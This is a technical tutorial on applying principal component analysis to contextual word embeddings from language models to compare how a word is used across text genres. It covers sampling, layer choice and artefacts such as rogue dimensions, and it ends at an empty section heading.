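# Finding axes of word usage across text genres with principal component analysis of language-model embeddings

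## What word vectors and principal components are

A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "human" has a different vector in a geology textbook than in a ghost story. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique from the early twentieth century, finds the directions along which a large set of vectors differ most. Researchers can combine the two to study how writers use a word. They collect a few thousand sentences that contain it from novels, scientific books and newspapers, compute the word's vector in each sentence, and find the main directions. They then read the sentences at the two ends of each direction to work out what separates them. They don't have to decide beforehand which differences to look for, but they do have to name the directions themselves, and they can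 easily misinterpret them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is several. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a fixed table, and these vectors make up layer 0. Each later layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors in the layer below, using an operation called attention to mix in information from other positions in the text. The vector of one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or contextual embedding.

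The base version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each of its hidden states has 768 numbers. In *Multi-context principal component analysis*, Wang, Bhate and colleagues (2026) used the last layer to study the word "human" in old books, so each occurrence (one appearance of the word in one sentence) was a point in a 768-dimensional space.

At layer 0, a token's vector holds only the token's identity and is unaffected by the rest of the sentence. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), an attempt to predict a model's vectors from the brain signals of people reading, compares layers 0 and 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Tracking the story can help a decoder predict the vectors at layer 20, but not those at layer 0.

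The part of the sentence that affects a word's vector depends on the model. Llama and GPT-2 are causal models, so a word's hidden state depends only on that word and the words before it. If one text begins "the study of human rights" and another "the study of human remains", a causal model gives "human" the same hidden state in both, at every layer, because the texts differ only after it. BERT also uses the words that follow, so its two vectors for "human" differ. This difference between the models is large for a word like "human", whose sense often depends on the next noun.

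Context also accumulates across a model's layers. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) ran 262,144 sentences through the small model Llama 3.2-1B and estimated the entropy of the hidden states at each layer, which is roughly how much information they carry. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off after more tokens, which is consistent with each layer adding more of the surrounding text.

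### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Older embeddings, such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), give each word a single vector, learned from which words appear near each other. All the senses of a word share that vector. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of "mouse", which can mean the rodent or the computer device. These vectors are useful for comparing words, but they can't show how the usage of one word varies, because each word has only one point.

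Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much the newer vectors vary with context in BERT, GPT-2 and an earlier model called ELMo. The input sentences had words in common, such as "dog" in one about a panda dog running on a road and another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. For each word, Ethayarajh took the vectors of all its occurrences at a given layer and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. If context had no effect, the average would be exactly 1. This average fell from the lower to the higher layers in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer the vectors were almost as context-specific as the measure allows.

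Raw cosines need correcting because hidden states lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, any two randomly chosen words have a cosine close to 1, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between such words.

Words such as "the", "of" and "to" turned out to have the most variable vectors. They don't have many dictionary senses, but they appear in a great variety of contexts. Ethayarajh concluded that this variety, more than the number of senses, drives the variation. The main directions in a word's vectors may therefore not line up with its dictionary entries.

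*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) provides a more recent but indirect measurement. It groups positions in a large body of Wikipedia text by the next token, then splits the variance of the late-layer hidden states exactly into variance between groups and variance within them. Variance within groups made up 79 to 91 percent of the total in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it made up 69 percent. Because the positions are grouped by the next token rather than the current one, these percentages do not apply directly to the occurrences of one word.

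The differences between a word's hidden states in different sentences are the data for studying usage. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares words with words, removes these differences in one of its set-ups by averaging each word's hidden states over several sentences, which again gives one vector per word.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

Each of a word's *n* occurrences is represented by a vector of *p* numbers. Centring subtracts the average of these vectors from each one. The average is the single vector with the smallest total squared distance to the occurrences, so it is the best fixed embedding for the word by that measure. The centred vectors show how the word's embedding varies from sentence to sentence.

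The next step is to compute the covariance matrix *S*, which has *p* rows and *p* columns. Its entry in row *j* and column *k* is the product of centred coordinates *j* and *k*, summed over all occurrences and divided by *n* − 1. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is positive when its two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

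Now pick a direction, a vector *a* of length 1, and take the dot product of each centred occurrence with it: multiply matching coordinates and add up. Each occurrence now has one number, its score, and the variance of the scores is *a*ᵀ*Sa*. The first component is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive it by maximising *a*ᵀ*Sa* under the condition that *a* keeps length 1, which leads to the equation

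*Sa* = λ*a*.

An eigenvector of *S* is a vector that *S* only stretches or shrinks, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Since *a*ᵀ*Sa* = λ*a*ᵀ*a* = λ, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the scores in that direction. So the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the largest variance among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the list of scores, whereas people who work on language models mostly use it for the direction.

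The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries of *S*. If *a* solves the equation, so does −*a*, so two programs can return the same component with opposite signs. The labels "positive" and "negative" therefore only distinguish the component's two poles.

### A worked example

Real hidden states have too many coordinates to work through by hand, so suppose a model used only two. The table lists a word's hypothetical vectors in seven sentences. Their average is (4, 3).

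| Sentence | Vector | After centring | Score, component 1 | Score, component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 4) | (3, 1) | 3.13 | 0.45 |
| B | (1, 1) | (−3, −2) | −3.58 | 0.45 |
| C | (1, 2) | (−3, −1) | −3.13 | −0.45 |
| D | (5, 2) | (1, −1) | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| E | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | 1.34 | −0.45 |
| F | (5, 3) | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| G | (4, 5) | (0, 2) | 0.89 | −1.79 |

The squares of the first centred coordinate sum to 30, the squares of the second sum to 12, and the products of the two sum to 12. Dividing these sums by *n* − 1 = 6 gives a covariance matrix with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). Its eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)(2 − λ) − 4 = 0, which simplifies to λ² − 7λ + 6 = 0, so they are 6 and 1.

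With λ = 6, the equation *Sa* = λ*a* reduces to *x* = 2*y*, which is the direction (2, 1). With λ = 1, it reduces to *y* = −2*x*, which is the direction (1, −2). Both vectors have length √5, so dividing each by √5 gives it length 1. The first component explains 6/7 of the variance, about 86 percent.

Sentence A has the centred vector (3, 1). Its score on the first component is (3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/√5 = 7/√5, about 3.13. Someone naming this component would look for what distinguishes sentence A, and perhaps E, from sentences B and C.

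### What the method guarantees

Suppose we keep only the first score of each sentence and rebuild the vectors from it. Sentence A becomes (2.8, 1.4) instead of (3, 1). Over all seven sentences, the squared errors add up to 6 out of a total squared spread of 42, so the first component misses one seventh of the variance. No other single direction would give a smaller error. More generally, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) write in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, that PCA preserves the most variance and has the smallest reconstruction error of all linear projections to a given number of dimensions.

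The method also guarantees that scores on different components are uncorrelated. For example, if the last two columns of the table are multiplied row by row, the products add up to zero, apart from rounding. A related technique, independent component analysis, is designed to make the scores independent, which is a stronger condition.

Neither guarantee concerns meaning. The components are chosen by variance, which depends on the scale of the coordinates. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that changing the unit of one variable is enough to change the components. The reconstruction guarantee also doesn't single out individual components when several are kept. Replacing the first five with any other five perpendicular directions that span the same space produces identical rebuilt vectors.

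Centring also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues note that principal component analysis ignores the mean. If the vectors for every use of "human" in a set of novels shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the principal components of those vectors would not change.

It also complicates the best-known result in Ethayarajh's study, that on average less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's vectors lies along their first principal component. This figure is what remains after subtracting the same share for random words. Ethayarajh treats it as an upper limit on how well a fixed embedding could replace the contextual ones, and the printed formula does not subtract the mean. But for vectors of similar length, a share computed that way cannot be lower than their average cosine similarity. In several middle layers of GPT-2, that average was about 0.6 even for random words, while the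 reported share before correction is around 30 percent. The computation therefore probably subtracted the mean at some point, which would have removed the best fixed embedding. The drop in self-similarity is stronger evidence that context matters.

A component can still have a clear meaning. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8 percent of the variance, and all nine measurements enter it with the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second explains 16.7 percent and contrasts length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. Both are easy to interpret because there are only nine variables and each has a name. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that components are often hard to interpret when there are many variables.

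### Factor analysis and word counts

Karl Pearson described principal component analysis in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. It is easily confused with factor analysis, which developed in psychology from Charles Spearman's work of 1904 onwards. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved factors produce the measurements and that each measurement adds its own noise, whereas principal component analysis makes no such assumptions about how the data arose. De Bodt and colleagues note that psychologists have mostly used factor analysis to extract factors they can interpret. The linguist Douglas Biber brought it to the study of genre by applying it to counts of grammatical features.

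The historian Ben Schmidt applied principal component analysis to word counts in a series of blog posts in 2010 and 2011. He treated each book as a point whose coordinates were the frequencies of particular words. The method rotates the axes without changing the data. *Second Principals* (2010), on his blog Sapping Attention, explains the idea with just the words "social", "political" and "spiritual". Books that use "political" a lot tend to use "social" too, so the best two-dimensional view of the points has one axis that mostly combines those two words and another that is mostly "spiritual".

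Sapping Attention's *First Principals* (2010) extended the analysis to the 100 most common words. The first component accounted for about 17 percent of the variation, with "she", "you", "he" and "could" at one pole and "the", "which", "these" and "is" at the other. Schmidt called it personal/impersonal, but stressed that the label was a big leap and might be wrong. The second component had "was" and "were" at one pole and "must", "will" and "if" at the other, and he called it narrative/normative. Books with "novel" in the title fell at the personal pole of the first component, as expected, but they leaned towards the normative side of the second, which made Schmidt wonder whether the name was a mistake. When a commenter asked what made the "was" and "were" pole narrative, he replied that nothing did.

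In Sapping Attention's *Fresh set of eyes* (February 2011), Schmidt pooled up to 200 random books from each subclass of the Library of Congress classification, treated each pool as one long text, and used the 10,000 most common words. On a plot of the first two components, the genres separated, and related subclasses sat visibly close together. Individual books separated less cleanly in Sapping Attention's *Vector Space, overlapping genres, and the world beyond keyword search* (2011), where psychology and geology books scattered widely on the same two components and overlapped a little. When Schmidt instead measured distances over all 10,000 words, 212 of about 350 psychology books were closer to psychology than to any other subclass. A plot that separates the averages of genres can still be a poor guide to individual books, and especially to individual sentences.

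In *PCA on years* (Sapping Attention, 2011), Schmidt applied the method to years of publication instead of genres. The first component put the years in nearly the right order without any information about dates, with "notwithstanding" and "circumstances" at the early end and "background" and "started" at the late end. It placed 1871 among the 1890s because that year's sample had unusually many magazines, which tend to use more modern language. The second component picked out words that peak or dip in the middle of the period. Schmidt saw that the arithmetic more or less forces this, since a component uncorrelated with a steady trend can have no overall trend of its own. He thought little of the later components.

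Schmidt could at least interpret a component from its word list, because each coordinate was a word. The 768 coordinates of a BERT hidden state have no such labels, so a reader has to return to the sentences to interpret a component.

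## Collecting uses of a word and extracting their vectors

Principal component analysis finds the largest differences among the vectors, whatever causes them. A novel that supplies a tenth of the sentences can produce its own component, and so can a mix of singular and plural forms. An analyst therefore has to decide first which sentences to collect, which model to use and which of its vectors to keep.

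### A precedent: "cell" in American English

Linguists who study changes in word meaning already collect vectors in much this way. In their standard set-up, which *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) follows, a model computes one vector for each occurrence of a target word, and the researchers compare the vectors from two periods. The same steps work for comparing genres if each sentence is labelled by genre instead of period.

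Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, studied 690 words in American texts from the 1960s to the 2000s. They trained ELMo on these texts, about 127 million words, and took vectors from its top layer. They projected the vectors for about 7,500 occurrences of "cell" onto two principal components. The plots for the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s each showed two vague clusters. They read about 20 random occurrences from the core of each cluster and found mostly prison cells in one and mostly biological cells in the other. In the 2000s a third cluster appeared, almost exclusively about mobile phones.

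They also computed a change score for every word between each pair of neighbouring decades. "Cell" had its highest score, 0.695, between the 1990s and the 2000s, but that was slightly below the average for all words. None of the ten highest scores belonged to a word that had clearly gained or lost a sense. Reading the sentences revealed other causes for these scores, most of which would also distort a comparison of genres.

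### Choosing the word

Principal component analysis can also be applied to the vectors of all the words in a text, without choosing a target word. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) does this for whole books. In Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the first component explained 6.64 percent of the variance and separated biological and geological terms from pronouns and conversational markers. The second separated places from the language of inference. Such axes help to find a book's themes, but they mix differences between words with differences between uses of the same word. Analyzing a single target word leaves only the differences between its uses.

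The word should be common, and the tokenizer should keep it as one token. Chen, Hůla and Dvořák, in *Analysis of the Semantic Vector Space Induced by a Neural Language Model*, started from 2,000 words and kept the 43 that occurred 5,700 to 6,000 times in a Wikipedia corpus and that the tokenizer did not split. The word doesn't need several dictionary senses. Fifteen of the 43 had only one sense in a sense-annotated corpus, and their clusters were not significantly less spread out than those of the other words. One of the 15, "developer", had separate clusters for game developers and software developers.

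Some words vary too much to be useful. The vectors of "progressive" were so scattered that the word got a high change score for every pair of decades. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest comparing random subsets of the same period. If a word differs as much between those subsets as between two periods, it is variable but has not necessarily changed. Comparing random halves of one genre would serve the same purpose when studying genres.

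Collecting only one exact form of a word is safest. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 25 models. In English, the classifiers identified a word's inflection, such as singular or plural, with roughly 90 to 100 percent accuracy at all depths. A sample that mixes "cell" and "cells" may therefore produce a component for grammatical number. Grammatical role can have a similar effect. In the American texts, uses of "phone" formed three clusters, one for subjects, one for objects, and one for compounds such as "phone number".

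Lower-casing a text can mix names with ordinary words. Kutuzov and colleagues lower-cased all their texts, including Chuck Hogan's 1996 novel *The Standoff*, which has a character named Banish. His name formed an isolated cluster among the uses of the verb "banish" and gave the word the highest change score of all. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent words, keeps the capitals because lower-casing would make the input less like the model's training text. With models that lower-case their input automatically, the analyst has to remove names beforehand.

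### Sampling the genres

Genre labels usually come from a catalogue and can be rough. Wang and colleagues searched the catalogue records for keywords, so a record with the subject "science fiction" matches both their science list and their fiction list. Broad labels also combine smaller genres. In *Probing visualizations of neural word embeddings for lexicographic use*, Tóth and Abdelzaher took 1,000 shuffled sentences containing "mouth" from the British National Corpus and added dictionary examples. The vectors split best into two clusters. One consisted mostly of sentences in the style of romantic fiction, while the other held all the dictionary senses, from the mouth of a river to a way of speaking. In a sample labelled only "fiction", the strength of the axis separating these clusters would depend on the share of romances.

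The genres compared can also be similar. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) compares "man" and "men" in science fiction and general fiction. It uses three language models to label the sense of each occurrence and checks the labels against human annotation of a sample. With such labels, an analyst can sample the same mix of senses from each genre, so that any remaining differences are in how the word is used within a sense.

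The rarer the usage one hopes to find, the more sentences one needs to collect. A usage that makes up 2 percent of occurrences appears about 20 times in 1,000 sentences, about as many as Kutuzov and colleagues read per cluster. The number of sentences also limits how much variation can be found. After centring, *n* vectors span at most *n* − 1 dimensions, so a few hundred sentences can't show all the variation in a 768-dimensional space.

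A simple formula shows how a single book can create an axis. Suppose a share *f* of the occurrences comes from one book, and their average vector lies at distance *d* from the average of the rest. The book then adds

*f*(1 − *f*)*d*²

to the variance along the line between the two averages. At 10 percent of the sample it adds 0.09*d*², and at 1 percent about 0.01*d*². A cap on the number of sentences per book is therefore effective, but it doesn't help much if *d* is very large. A single long article about share dealings supplied 27 sentences with "indirectly" to the American texts. They were less than 3 percent of the word's occurrences and still formed a visible cluster.

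The same formula applies to the genres. When two genres are the same size, *f* = ½ and *f*(1 − *f*) is at its largest, so a pooled analysis gives the difference between their averages the greatest possible weight. Equal samples are still preferable because they give each genre's internal variation the same chance to appear, but it is better to keep the genres separate until the decomposition.

Each genre's texts need to be balanced across time periods. If the science comes mostly from the 1990s and the fiction mostly from the 1960s, no later analysis can separate the effects of genre from those of date. Usage can change suddenly from one decade to the next. For example, "mg" (milligram) appears in the phrase "mg cholesterol" 128 times in the texts from the 1990s and 123 times in those from the 2000s, but never in earlier texts, because the later ones include recipes with nutritional information.

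Topics are harder to balance, since what people write about is part of how they use a word. In Tóth and Abdelzaher's data, uses of "risk" separated partly into health and business. If the science sample contained only medical books, this difference in topic would look like a difference between science and fiction. Sampling texts on many subjects and recording the subject of each at least makes the problem visible.

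### Which vector to keep

If the model splits the target word into several tokens, each token has its own vector, and one must be chosen or the vectors combined. Llama 3.1, for example, splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, *Everyone Was Right*, and Li and Subramani keep only the last token's vector, while *From Associations to Activations* averages the vectors of all the tokens. In a causal model, an advantage of using the last token is that only its vector can reflect the whole word, because it comes after the others.

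An early result for GPT-2 supports this choice. Wolfe and Caliskan (*VAST*, 2022) tested how well a word's vector predicts human ratings of its pleasantness. They used 5,494 words that GPT-2 keeps whole and 5,494 that it splits, each in a random sentence from Reddit. For whole words, the correlation with the ratings was already 0.70 at layer 0. For split words, it peaked at 0.46 at layer 8 of 12, and the vector of the last piece predicted the ratings better than the average of all the pieces' vectors. Split words are also rarer, and the comparison doesn't control for frequency, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

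Newer evidence instead favours summing the vectors of a term's tokens. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise drug groups from hidden states in Llama-based models. The classifiers were almost perfect on the summed vectors and much worse on single tokens. However, that task depends on a term's general meaning, not on how its use varies between sentences. If the target word is a single token, there is no need to choose between the two methods.

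Two other options are the average of all the vectors in the sentence and the vector of a special token that BERT adds at the start of its input, which can serve as a summary. Both describe the sentence more than the word. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the target makes up a twentieth of the average, and two occurrences in the same sentence would get identical vectors. The average also isn't needed to capture context, at least in BERT. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on word vectors from five-word sentences to tell, for example, whether the subject was animate. With BERT, the classifiers did well on the vector of any word in the sentence.

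### Text on one side or both

The same experiment shows a drawback of using a causal model. The classifier had severe difficulty when it got a Llama vector from a position before the relevant noun. Feng and colleagues also tested Llama models with additional training that lets them use the text on both sides of a word. This improved the representation of the text after the word but weakened that of the text before it, and the models needed a further round of training to recover both. Another group instead feeds the model the same text twice and takes the vector from the second copy.

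Causal models are not worse at everything. Unmodified Llama models predicted human ratings of concreteness about as well as BERT did. But telling uses of one word apart is closer to what Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured in 21 models. They used words with two unrelated meanings and ten sentences for each meaning. Their score is the number of degrees by which two vectors are closer, on average, when the meaning is the same, after a correction for the similarity of random words. Some of the English results, each at the model's best layer, were:

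| Model | Text it uses | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, uncased | both sides | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3 large | both sides | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| RoBERTa base | both sides | 11 of 12 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 | before the word | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | before the word | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | before the word | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | before the word | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

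DeBERTa did best, though it has only about a twentieth of Llama's parameters. But RoBERTa did worse than Llama, so using the context on both sides of a word is not enough by itself. GPT-4o also wrote the sentences, and natural sentences probably give fewer clues. BERT-like models are still a reasonable default. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes recent work on meaning change in which generative models write example sentences or definitions, but a BERT-like model still measures the change.

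### Which layer to use

Many studies take the last layer. Feng and colleagues argue that it should contain the most context, and Kutuzov and colleagues chose it because it had worked best in earlier tests. The table suggests that the last layer is often a poor choice. The best layer is just past the middle in BERT base and in the first fifth of the network in Llama. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 result that agrees with this, with the peak for word meaning at layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama 2.

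*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) found a related pattern in three causal models. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between the vectors of a word in two senses was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers. The late vectors still carried the distinction. When one was moved into the other sentence, about 95 percent of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence it came from. But principal component analysis works on distances, so it would give the distinction less weight in the late layers.

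This evidence is weaker than Ma and colleagues', because Scott and colleagues didn't compare different sentences that use a word in the same sense. In some of their pairs, including one with "bank", the words that show which sense is meant come after the target word, where they can't affect its vector in a causal model.

Li and Subramani's classifiers identified a word's base form with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in early layers and less accurately in later ones. The decline may not be smooth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a middle region where a token's identity is harder to recover but the wording may still have a strong influence. In GPT-2, Wolfe and Caliskan found that context began to dominate after layer 8. When they placed words in sentences whose pleasantness clashed with their own, the correlation with the ratings fell to 0.55 by layer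 11, compared with 0.76 in a neutral sentence.

Middle layers have a drawback in some models. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of components explained over 90 percent of the variance in these layers, and a few coordinates took extreme values at the same depths. The extreme values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. *Everyone Was Right* handles such coordinates by dividing each one by its standard deviation before the decomposition.

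The best way to choose a layer is to test each one on the target word. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that share a word, along with people's ratings of how related the word's two uses are. At each layer, it measures how much of the variation in the ratings is explained by the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. An analyst could rate a hundred pairs from the corpus and run the same test.

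### A specification

This version is for English texts and BERT base. The numbers are rules of thumb.

1. Choose one exact word form that the uncased BERT tokenizer keeps whole, and one part of speech. Discard names before the tokenizer removes the capitals.
2. Choose three genres and five periods. For each combination, draw 400 sentences at random, with no more than 10 from one text and 20 from one author. This gives 6,000 sentences. If one combination falls short, reduce all of them equally.
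3. Remove duplicate sentences before drawing. For each sentence, record the genre, subgenre, subject, author, title, year and grammatical role of the word.
4. Run each sentence through the unmodified model on its own. Save the hidden state of the word's first occurrence at layer 7, counting the fixed table as layer 0, and at layer 12 for comparison.
5. Publish the code, the model version, the random seed and the sentences. Where copyright prevents that, as with the science fiction in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, publish the edition and position of each sentence instead.

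## Computing the components and recognising artefacts

The specification above yields a matrix *X* with 6,000 rows, one per occurrence, and 768 columns, one per coordinate of BERT's hidden states. Software can decompose this matrix in seconds. Most of the work is preparing it and checking the leading components, since these often have little to do with meaning.

### Preparing the matrix

The analyst can centre data from several genres by subtracting either the overall average or each genre's own average. The second method removes the differences between genre averages.

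Length normalisation, which is optional, divides each vector by its own length, so the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It should come before centring, because normalising centred vectors would make occurrences close to the average count as much as the most unusual ones. In the worked example, sentence F has the centred vector (1, 0) and sentence B has (−3, −2), but normalising these would put both at distance 1 from the average.

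Standardisation divides each centred column by its standard deviation, so every coordinate has variance 1. This can change which sentences appear at the poles. In the worked example, the two coordinates have variances 5 and 2, and their correlation is 2/√10, about 0.63. After standardisation the eigenvalues are 1.63 and 0.37, and the first component weights both coordinates equally instead of in a ratio of two to one. Sentence G rises from joint third place to second, and sentence D moves from the positive side to the negative side.

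The drawback of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is that a coordinate containing mostly noise counts as much as an informative one. If the uses of "human" are unusually spread out along one coordinate, dividing by the word's own standard deviation hides this, whereas dividing by the standard deviation over a general sample of words preserves it.

### Singular value decomposition

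Most software doesn't compute the covariance matrix at all. It factorises the prepared matrix directly:

*X* = *USV*ᵀ.

The columns of *V* are the components, and *US* contains the scores. *S* is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and each eigenvalue is the square of the corresponding singular value divided by *n* − 1. The unstandardised worked example has singular values 6 and √6, so the eigenvalues are 36/6 = 6 and 6/6 = 1, as before. This method loses less numerical precision than computing the covariance matrix first.

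The sign of a component is arbitrary, so it helps to set it by a fixed rule. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* chooses the sign that makes each component's largest entry in absolute value positive.

### How many components to keep

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in decreasing order. If the curve drops steeply and then flattens, the analyst keeps the components before the bend. Word vectors may not produce a clear bend. In the four books that *Semantic burstiness* examines in detail, the first 20 components each explain about 1.9 percent of the variance on average, and the next 30 about 0.65 percent each. The study keeps the first 20, which together explain 35 to 39 percent, and calls this number "conventional rather than principled".

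Parallel analysis replaces the visual judgement with a comparison against shuffled data. The analyst shuffles each column of *X* separately, which preserves the variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. After repeating this perhaps 100 times, the analyst keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues of the same rank from the shuffled data. A course chapter by SOCR, a statistics education project at the University of Michigan, teaches this method along with two others. The broken-stick rule compares the explained variances with the lengths of the pieces of a randomly broken stick, and cross-validation tests how well a given number of components reconstructs data left out of the fit.

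Shuffled data are a useful reference because even noise has a largest eigenvalue well above the average. For 6,000 occurrences and 768 standardised, unrelated coordinates, random-matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(768/6000))² = 1.84, although every coordinate has variance 1. For the 400 occurrences of a single genre and period, it predicts about 5.7. Running PCA separately on small groups will therefore produce large first components even from noise.

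Passing the test only means that some coordinates vary together more than they would by chance. The coordinates of hidden states nearly always do, so dozens of components may pass, including many that are impossible to name.

Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD*, propose choosing the number of components by comparing a range of values. For each number *K*, they reduce text vectors to *K* components and use regression to find the direction that best predicts a trait of the writers. They then give each direction two scores. The interpretability score measures whether the words near the two poles form coherent clusters that line up with the direction, with a correction for the variance that *K* components explain. The stability score measures how little the direction changes from one *K* to the next. They smooth both scores over neighbouring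 values of *K* and choose the smallest *K* with the highest average of the two.

The test case was 349 short posts about AI by people who had also filled in a narcissism questionnaire. For one of two narcissism traits, the sweep over odd numbers of components from 1 to 119 selected 15, which explained half the variance. The resulting direction had words like "innovation" and "partnership" at one pole and "ridiculous" and "absurd" at the other. With 120 components, the clusters were diffuse and hard to interpret.

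This sweep doesn't transfer directly to plain principal component analysis, where the first component is the same whether the analyst keeps 5 or 50. It is useful when a later step, such as a rotation or a regression, depends on *K*, the number of components kept. Because the sweep is used to select interpretable results, the interpretability of the selected result is weak evidence that the direction is real. For reading sentences, it is reasonable to start with 20 components and report whether the conclusions change with 10 or 40.

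### A few very large coordinates

In some layers, a few coordinates are so large that they dominate the cosine similarity between embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They computed each pair's cosine similarity before and after removing the coordinates that contributed most. When they removed one of the 768 coordinates in BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the original ones. The figure was 23 percent after removing three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, and 99.8 percent after removing one from word2vec. The narrow cone that Ethayarajh had described thus lay mostly along a few "rogue dimensions".

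The coordinates that dominated the cosines correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero, measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed, and found that these coordinates affected the predictions less than their size suggested. They then standardised the coordinates, which brought the cosines closer to human similarity judgements and removed the apparent decline in quality in the last layers.

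Rogue dimensions have a large average and a large variance, and centring removes only the average. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, and all are uncorrelated. That one coordinate then accounts for 93 percent of the variance, so the first component is almost identical to it. Normalising each vector's length cannot replace standardising the coordinates. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180 while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate makes up about 99 percent of a typical vector's length, so dividing by the length is nearly the same as dividing by that coordinate.

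A component's squared entries add up to 1, so if one of them is more than half, the component is mostly a single coordinate. Another sign is that the component's eigenvalue hardly changes in parallel analysis, because shuffling the values within each coordinate leaves that coordinate's variance intact.

Later work shows that the problem depends on the model. Li and Subramani found that the variance collapsed to a few components in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but became concentrated only gradually in BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. For BERT, this suggests that rogue dimensions may distort principal components less than cosines, which are also affected by a dimension's large average value. But Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance, which does not depend on these averages, so each layer still needs checking.

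Large coordinates can also matter to the model's predictions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layers of eight newer causal models for coordinates that were extreme for at least half of all inputs, and found between 4 and 38 per model. Setting all of them to zero at once lowered the accuracy of next-token prediction from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in Qwen-14B and from 43.0 to 34.3 percent in Pythia-12B, but barely changed it in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In most of the models, these coordinates raise the probability of common tokens such as "the" and "and". A component built from them might therefore sort uses of "human" by whether a common word is likely to come next, which is an aspect of usage but probably not the one the analyst was looking for.

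Macocco and colleagues distinguish these coordinates from "massive activations", which can be 1,000 times the average but occur only at particular positions or on particular tokens, such as punctuation marks. Massive activations are most prominent in the middle layers. They often affect the first token of the input, so with a causal model it is safest to discard sentences that begin with the target word.

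### Small groups of unusual sentences

Outlying rows can distort components, as outlying columns can. In *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean*, Li, Li and Yao (2026) analyse data in which a small fraction of the samples comes from a distribution with a different average. These samples can strongly distort the leading components, and existing robust versions of principal component analysis can't handle them when there are many coordinates. Li, Li and Yao prove that the eigenvalues caused by such shifts are separable from those of the original data, and they remove the unwanted components by adding a further shift.

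Suppose that 5 percent of the sentences come from romances and that the data are standardised. By the formula *f*(1 − *f*)*d*², an average offset *d* of about 6.2 adds a variance of 1.84, as much as the largest eigenvalue expected from noise. This offset is small compared with the distance between two random occurrences, which is typically about 39, so plots of individual sentences might not show it at all. The subgenre labels recorded during sampling make it easy to check whether one small group fills a pole.

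### Position and punctuation

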